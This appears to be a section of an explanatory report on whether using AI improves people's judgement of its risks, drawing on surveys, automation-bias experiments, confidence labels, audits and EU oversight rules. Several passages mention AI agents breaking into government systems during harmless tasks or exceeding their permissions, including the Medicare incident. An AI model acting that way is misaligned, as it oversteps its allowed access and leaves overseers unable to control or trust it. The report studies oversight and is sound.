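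Mollick also tells readers to assume that the AI they are using is the worst they will ever use. This is sensible advice for anyone thinking about future risks, but it comes from reading his book, and someone could use today's tool for a year without thinking of it.

### Two regulators

Two hypothetical regulators must agree on rules for AI agents in government offices. One has used AI every day for a year but reads no incident reports, while the other has never used AI but reads every report.

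| Question | Who judges it better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI draft a usable planning notice today? | The daily user | She can try it this afternoon |
| Will busy staff check the drafts? | Probably the daily user | She knows how tempting it is to skip the check |
| Can an agent with a harmless task break into a government system? | The report reader | She has read about one that did |
| How long can a break-in go unnoticed? | The report reader | Reports give the dates, at least for break-ins that somebody found |
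| How often do agents cause serious incidents? | Neither | The user has seen too few tasks, and the reader doesn't know how many tasks went well |
| What will agents be able to do in 2030? | Neither | Nobody has used them or reported on them yet |

The daily user and the report reader can estimate the frequency of incidents better together than alone. Suppose government offices give agents 10 million tasks a year. The user has set 2,500 of these without a serious incident, so by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 12,000 incidents a year. The reader has read about 200 separate incidents in those offices, so there were at least that many. Together, their evidence gives a very wide range, from about 200 to 12,000, and the upper limit holds only if the user's tasks were typical and she would have noticed an incident. But either of them could easily have been much further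 off alone, because the user might have assumed that incidents hardly ever happen and the reader that they happen all the time.

Their mistakes would also lead to different rules. The user might approve agents with broad access because hers has behaved well. The reader might ban a summarising tool that saves staff hours and has never caused trouble, because the reports she reads cover only what went wrong. The reader's knowledge seems more important for rules on agents with access to government systems, since one bad incident could outweigh a lot of saved time. The user's knowledge is probably more important for rules on everyday drafting.

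### Why familiar risks can feel smaller

Daily use may also change how risky AI feels without adding any information about the risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants also rated qualities such as how new each risk was, how much control people had over it and how much they dreaded it. They tended to rate the same hazards as new, involuntary and poorly understood.

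The research gives only indirect support for the idea that someone who chose to use a chatbot and has got used to it will become less afraid of AI in general. Fischhoff and Slovic compared technologies with each other, but did not follow people to see whether those who used a technology more came to fear it less. *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic's review of this work, also reports that lay people's sense of risk followed dread more closely than unfamiliarity. A user could therefore be at ease with her chatbot and still dread what AI might do in a war.

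It is also unclear whether becoming less afraid would be an error. Many of the hazards in Slovic's review could be measured by yearly deaths, and experts' ratings closely followed those numbers. AI's wider risks have no such count, so there is no simple way to tell whether the calm user or the alarmed non-user is more accurate.

Slovic also observed that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can disturb the public more than a train crash that kills many people, because people take the small accident as a sign of worse to come. The Medicare incident may be an example. It did little known damage, yet Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, describes officials as furious that OpenAI took months to disclose it. That reaction seems reasonable, because an agent that can get into a statistics server might get into something more important.

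### Surveys of users and non-users

In a survey reported in Gallup's *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, US adults were asked to choose between two statements: 49% chose the one that said AI was just another technological advance that people would learn to use for their benefit, and 49% chose the one that said it was very different from earlier advances and threatened to harm humans and society. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the first statement, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup suggests that acceptance may follow as more people use AI.

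People's views could equally determine whether they use AI. Suppose 1,000 adults never change their minds, and half see AI as just another advance while the other half see it as a threat. If 71 of the unworried and 29 of the worried use AI daily, then 71% of daily users are unworried. If 144 of the unworried and 266 of the worried never use it, then 35% of non-users are unworried. This reproduces Gallup's gap even though using AI changed nobody's mind.

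Gallup's other results suggest that something like this accounts for at least part of the gap. In the same survey, 64% of adults planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. People who used smart devices, such as robotic vacuums, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-users to choose the favourable statement. People can't learn much about whether AI threatens society from using a robotic vacuum, so owners probably differ from other people in their general attitude to technology.

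Another problem is that no statement fits someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do enormous good, or someone who thinks it is an ordinary technology that will do harm.

A YouGov poll of 1,110 US citizens in late 2024 seems to point the other way. Overall, 36% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But only 12% of respondents, about 133 people, claimed to know that much, so the 49% figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The poll also measured self-rated knowledge rather than use, and self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. Some respondents may have read a lot about AI because it already worried them.

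Anthropic's comparison of its own staff with the public comes closer to testing the effect of heavy use. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026. According to a Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what would come next.

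| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

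The agreement on present abilities poses a problem for the argument that using AI improves people's judgement of it. Anthropic's staff build and use advanced AI every day, so if people needed heavy use to know what AI can do, the public's answers should have been quite different from theirs. One reason they weren't may be that most of the public now has some experience with AI. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Averages can also hide a lot of individual error, since people who overestimate AI cancel out those who underestimate it.

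Sacher and colleagues suggest that the groups disagree about 2030 because they have had different experiences of AI, which is plausible given how much more time the staff say they save. Selection and self-interest may also contribute, since people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company, and once there they have a stake in its success. The surveys also differed in how they handled uncertainty. Between 12% and 21% of the public, depending on the question, answered that they didn't know, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff who didn't know could only skip the question.

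When the polling company Morning Consult repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. People's own use of AI is very unlikely to have changed much in a month, so news is a more likely cause.

None of these surveys can show who is right. The forecasts for 2030 can be checked in a few years, but whether AI is "just another technological advance" may never be settled, because it is partly a judgement about what counts as progress.

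### Officials and legislators

ICMA, an association of local government managers, describes a survey of 2,000 public employees in which nearly half used AI tools at work.

Some politicians are known to use chatbots. Documents that *New Scientist* obtained in 2025 showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the same year that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

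All three presumably learned something about what chatbots can do. But none of them got much feedback from these uses. Kyle could see that the answer about small businesses sounded sensible, but he would have needed other evidence to know whether it was right. The vote in Porto Alegre showed that ChatGPT could write an ordinance that councillors would accept, but it didn't show whether the ordinance would work.

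The most detailed evidence on officials comes from *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), which analysed an October 2020 survey of 690 US local officials. Horowitz and Kahn scored each official's AI use from 0 to 3, based on whether they reported using AI at home or at work and whether they used services like Netflix or Pandora that recommend films or music. Each additional point was associated with 0.235 points more support for self-driving vehicles on a five-point scale, and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery.

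Officials who reported more AI use were also more supportive of five of the survey's nine other applications, including emergency calls and decisions about transplant lists, though the standard for statistical significance was fairly lenient. The link was not significant for the other four, which included prison sentences and the use of military force. Concern about biased algorithms was a more consistent predictor, with a significant link for all nine.

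Using film recommendations seems unlikely to teach anyone about autonomous surgery. The same doubt applies to ridesharing apps such as Uber. Officials who had often used them were 23.5% more supportive of self-driving vehicles, although those services used human drivers. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that these officials were already used to handing over the driving. If so, their experience made them more comfortable with the idea but gave them no evidence about whether the vehicles were safe.

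However, the officials' policy views often differed from their personal preferences. Horowitz and Kahn found that 39% of officials supported self-driving vehicles more than they wanted to ride in one, and 10% were more willing to ride in one than to support the technology.

*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* covers officials surveyed in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Any change in their views between those years could come from using chatbots or, equally, from the heavy news coverage of them.

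This research measures what policymakers support or worry about, but none of it measures how using AI affects the accuracy of their risk judgements. A policymaker can become more supportive of AI while her estimate of its risks becomes either more or less accurate.

Researchers could test accuracy directly by giving a randomly chosen half of several hundred officials an AI agent for three months, and asking all of them for probabilities on questions that will be answered within a year, such as whether their own agency will record an agent exceeding its permissions. Comparing the two groups' Brier scores would show whether use had improved the forecasts, and random assignment would rule out the possibility that better forecasters had chosen to use AI more. Such a study would work best for fairly common failures, because a year might not contain enough serious incidents to distinguish skill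 from luck in forecasting them.

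## Training and feedback that improve risk judgement

Giving officials an AI agent for three months would test whether use alone improves their judgement. Employers who can't wait for that result can combine use with practice with failures, lessons on where a tool goes wrong, warnings, better signals of each answer's reliability or a proper trial. Researchers have tested most of these, usually on small groups or artificial tasks, and some work much better than others.

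### Practising with failures

Someone who learns only from a reliable tool may never see it fail, so one remedy is to make it fail on purpose during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 participants who ran a simulated control room, where an automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while the others were only told that this could happen.

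People who had experienced missed alarms during training relied less blindly on the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But the training did not affect how carefully they checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they acted on a wrong one.

A companion experiment, also with 24 people, focused on the diagnoses. The researchers recorded how much information each participant looked up before accepting the aid's advice. Experiencing failures of the aid during training made people check more, though some still checked too little. The people who acted on false advice tended to have checked least.

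Practice with one kind of failure seems to make people watch for that kind. The experiment used small groups, however, and may not have detected a modest effect of the missed alarms on wrong diagnoses. If a law firm plants invented cases in a training exercise, its associates may learn to look up citations but still not notice when a real case is cited for the wrong point.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both this review and the paper on the missed-alarm experiment. Their findings are compatible if training makes the errors rarer without eliminating them. An employer would also want to know how long the extra caution lasts once people return to a tool that nearly always works.

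### Teaching people where a model fails

Instead of leaving users to discover a model's weaknesses, a trainer can describe them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined a method that finds groups of questions on which a model often fails, describes each group in words and teaches users to avoid the model there. They use two numbers to decide whether a group is worth teaching:

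coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A lesson would miss most of the model's errors if it was about a group with low coverage, and would mostly warn people against correct answers if the group had a low error ratio. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model gets at least one in three answers wrong in a group that meets it.

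There was less to teach users about the better model. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by topic, GPT-3.5-turbo had five groups above the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. A user who perfectly learned the lesson about that one group would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but such lessons probably get harder to write as models improve, and each new model needs its own.

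To test whether people can use such lessons, Stringham and colleagues asked 20 participants whether they would use AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. Participants then learned about GPT-3.5-turbo's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Participants without graduate-level training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the rest.

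Some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice, because no group repeated them without the lessons. The participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues recruited them after most people in an online pilot misunderstood the task or made little effort.

The lessons also did some harm. Accuracy at predicting the model's performance rose from 13% to 87% on general factual questions but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. These figures each come from very few questions, so their exact sizes mean little, but a lesson that users misapply can leave them worse informed.

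Being able to anticipate errors doesn't always lead to better answers. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues (2023), people who learned the same descriptions answered no more questions correctly with the model's help than before. Stringham and colleagues did not measure again whether people answered more questions correctly, so both results may well be right.

Training people to avoid a model helps only those who have a better alternative. In a group of questions with an error ratio of 0.5, the model gets two answers in three right. A user who could answer half of those questions herself would lower her accuracy from 67% to 50% by avoiding the model, while a specialist who could answer 90% would raise hers. Such training therefore probably helps people with domain expertise most. At work, someone without that expertise can also ask a colleague, which multiple-choice tests don't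 allow.

### Warnings about AI error

Employers can warn everybody at almost no cost. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on an easy task. Participants pretended to be doctors and looked for an invented disease in tissue samples. The right answer depended only on which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its mistake.

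The table gives their error rates on samples with that mix. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about AI errors | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | Nothing | about 30% | about 28% |
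| | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment suggests that employers should state how often a tool is wrong rather than how often it is right, but the difference between the groups given each figure was not statistically significant. The general warning almost halved errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. Averaged over both experiments, people made errors on about 24% of these samples with the warning and 32% without it. People working without the AI made errors on 4%, so the warning removed less than a third of the extra errors associated with using the AI.

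The warning may have done more to stop people from carrying the AI's mistake into their own later work. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had worked without AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people. They did not find a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which would have been stronger evidence, but the second experiment also suggests a protective effect.

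After the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. The group that had read nothing about errors came closest, at 22%, compared with 27% and 35% in the other groups, but had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Knowing a tool's error rate did not make them look more carefully at individual samples, even though the colours were clearly visible.

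Professionals would have more at stake than these participants, but they would see the same warning every day and might stop reading it. Most AI errors are also harder to spot than a wrong label on a two-coloured picture, and a warning that prompts people to check for errors doesn't help them recognise one.

### Confidence labels

A label showing how confident the AI is in each answer could help people decide which answers to recheck first, which a general warning can't do because it applies to every answer equally. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, half of which were correct.

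The AI's confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles, meaning high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on five. Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with appropriate labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

Misleading confidence labels caused both overreliance and underreliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong but showed high confidence, roughly one in three people who had started with a right answer gave it up, compared with one in eight when it was wrong and showed low confidence. When the AI was right but showed low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer ignored the AI's answer.

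Fregosi and colleagues describe the fitting labels as well calibrated, but these labels also perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. No real system does this, so the 20-point gain is a best case. Some of the difference could also come from the puzzles, because the fitting and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles and everyone solved them in the same order.

Participants could hardly tell fitting labels from misleading ones. They rated the AI's help at 2.21 out of 4 when the labels fitted and 2.09 when the labels were misleading. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed the mismatch, but the difference is too small to protect people from misleading labels.

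An employer can test whether an AI tool's confidence labels are reliable. Suppose a firm checks 400 of the tool's answers, half labelled high confidence and half low. If 95% of the high-confidence answers and 60% of the low-confidence ones are right, staff should spend their checking time on the low-confidence answers. If about 85% of each group are right, the firm would do better to hide the labels. It would need to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

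### Displays of internal activity

Users normally judge a chatbot only by what it writes. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether people judge a chatbot better when they can also see measurements of the model's internal activity. The study scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

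For each trait, they averaged the model's internal activity while it followed instructions to show the trait, then subtracted the average while it followed instructions to show the opposite. This gave a direction v in the space of the model's internal activity. If a is the activity just before the model replies, the score is

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

A high score means the activity lies far along the direction associated with the trait. The researchers rescaled the scores to make them comparable.

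In the first session, 246 US adults read a chatbot's instructions, predicted six of its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. After the conversation, their ratings were further on average from the chatbot's internal scores, which they did not see. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for an ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a chatbot with permission to role-play.

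In the second session, some participants saw a chart of the internal scores. Their final ratings were moderately more accurate (by 0.36 standard deviations) than those of people without a chart, and a chart that changed after every message worked better than a fixed one. People who never saw a chart finished the study more confident that they could predict the chatbot, though they had become no better at it. Similarly, in earlier experiments, users without feedback didn't lose trust in their assistant even when it was always wrong.

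Karny and colleagues measured accuracy against the same internal scores that the chart displayed. One participant ignored the chart, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. This counted as a large error because the internal empathy score had been negative throughout. But the chatbot's replies did read as supportive, so the participant may have been right about how it behaved.

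The researchers showed that the scores closely followed how strongly the instructions called for a trait. This makes the scores meaningful, but it doesn't show that they predict a chatbot's behaviour better than its own words do. A stronger test would ask users to forecast something observable, such as whether the chatbot will agree with a false statement in its next reply. A lawyer or doctor would also need to see a measure closer to accuracy, which none of the six traits provides.

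### Trials on one's own work

Professionals can already get better feedback by testing a tool on tasks from their own jobs and checking every result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this with work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye judged the models by the standards they expect of human work (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In the October 2026 round, which covered 11 tasks and six models, the two leading models averaged 65% (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

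The next round showed why a general benchmark is a poor substitute. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a manager at Epoch who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either. But when graded by hand on Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

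A different set of tasks can reverse the ranking of models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, although they considered it bad at software engineering. So a law firm should apply Epoch's method to its own tasks rather than rely on Epoch's ranking.

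A trial improves on ordinary use only if the firm chooses the tasks in advance and includes some that staff no longer give to AI. Staff also need to write down what counts as acceptable before they see the results. People should do the grading, because the models in Epoch's trial tended to rate their own output above a human's even when the human's was better.

Small trials are imprecise, however. With 11 tasks, a complete failure on one lowers the average by nine points, so two tasks could account for a 17-point gap. Small trials are even less informative about rare errors. If a tool made no serious error in 11 tasks, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. The results also go out of date quickly, since both of October's top performers had successors by November.

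### When an audit and an overseer disagree

To measure rare errors, an organisation needs to audit a large sample of outputs, and the result may contradict what its staff remember. Suppose an audit of 2,000 outputs finds 12 serious errors, a rate of 0.6%. The tool's overseer, who has used it 500 times and recalls no serious error, suspects the auditors are exaggerating.

If she noticed every error, her record would be surprising. The chance of a clean record at the audited rate would be

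(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If she notices only one error in five, the rate at which she sees errors is 0.12%, and the chance becomes

(1 − 0.0012)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Even if the audit was exactly right, more than half of such overseers would have a clean record, so her memory is very little evidence against the audit.

A comparison with a specific alternative shows how little her record weighs. Suppose she believes that the true rate is 0.1%.

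| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 0.6% | Chance if the rate is 0.1% | How strongly it favours one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, every error noticed | 5% | 61% | 12 to 1 for 0.1% |
| Clean record, one error in five noticed | 55% | 90% | 1.6 to 1 for 0.1% |
| 12 errors in 2,000 audited outputs | 11% | About one in a million | 100,000 to 1 for 0.6% |

Even an overseer who never missed an error should trust the audit over her own record if it covered the same kind of work. Her experience could matter if the work differed. For example, if all 12 errors were in translated documents and she handles only English ones, both the audit and her record could be correct. She should ask the auditors for the errors by document type and model version. Auditors also miss errors, which would make the true rate higher than 0.6%.

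The organisation can also measure what share of errors she notices. It could plant 20 known errors among the outputs she reviews, and remove any she misses before the documents go out. If she catches four, her true detection rate is probably between 6% and 44%. The estimate is rough, but the test would also give her practice at spotting errors.

### What the rules ask of overseers

Lawmakers rely on people to catch AI errors, and some rules require those people to be trained. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to take steps to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. Suppliers must design these so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

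In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and replacing the literacy duty with a task for governments. Organisations therefore need to check which version applies. The 2024 wording still shows what lawmakers expected human oversight to achieve.

The literacy duty is sensible, since people who don't know that a chatbot can invent a source have little reason to check one. But an employer could try to meet it with a general course, and the physicians with 20 hours of AI training still made more mistakes when the advice they received contained errors. The results of Stringham and colleagues support more specific lessons about the tool that staff use. They also suggest testing whether staff can predict its failures, because people may misapply what they have learned.

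Article 14 mentions that overseers can rely too much on a system. Vicente and Matute's warning made people aware of roughly the same problem, but in their third experiment, people who had read it still made eight times as many errors on the affected samples as people without AI. The power to override a system also doesn't help when the overseer misses the error. The article's design requirements may help more, because suppliers can build in signals that help people decide what to check. Fregosi and colleagues' results show that those signals also need testing.

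Military AI has a similar rule, though it is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote the training clause of a 2023 political declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

This clause goes beyond awareness and calls for training that reduces the bias. The control room experiments offer some evidence that training can do this, if trainees experience the kinds of failure they will have to catch. The West Point study is less clear evidence, because the cadets' resistance to wrong advice may have come from their skill at identifying aircraft.

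Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define what competencies overseers need. A hospital could add a warning to the screen, give its radiologists a half-day course and record that everyone attended, without learning whether any of them can catch a cancer that the AI missed. To find out, it would have to show them scans with known cancers that the AI had left unmarked and count how many they found.
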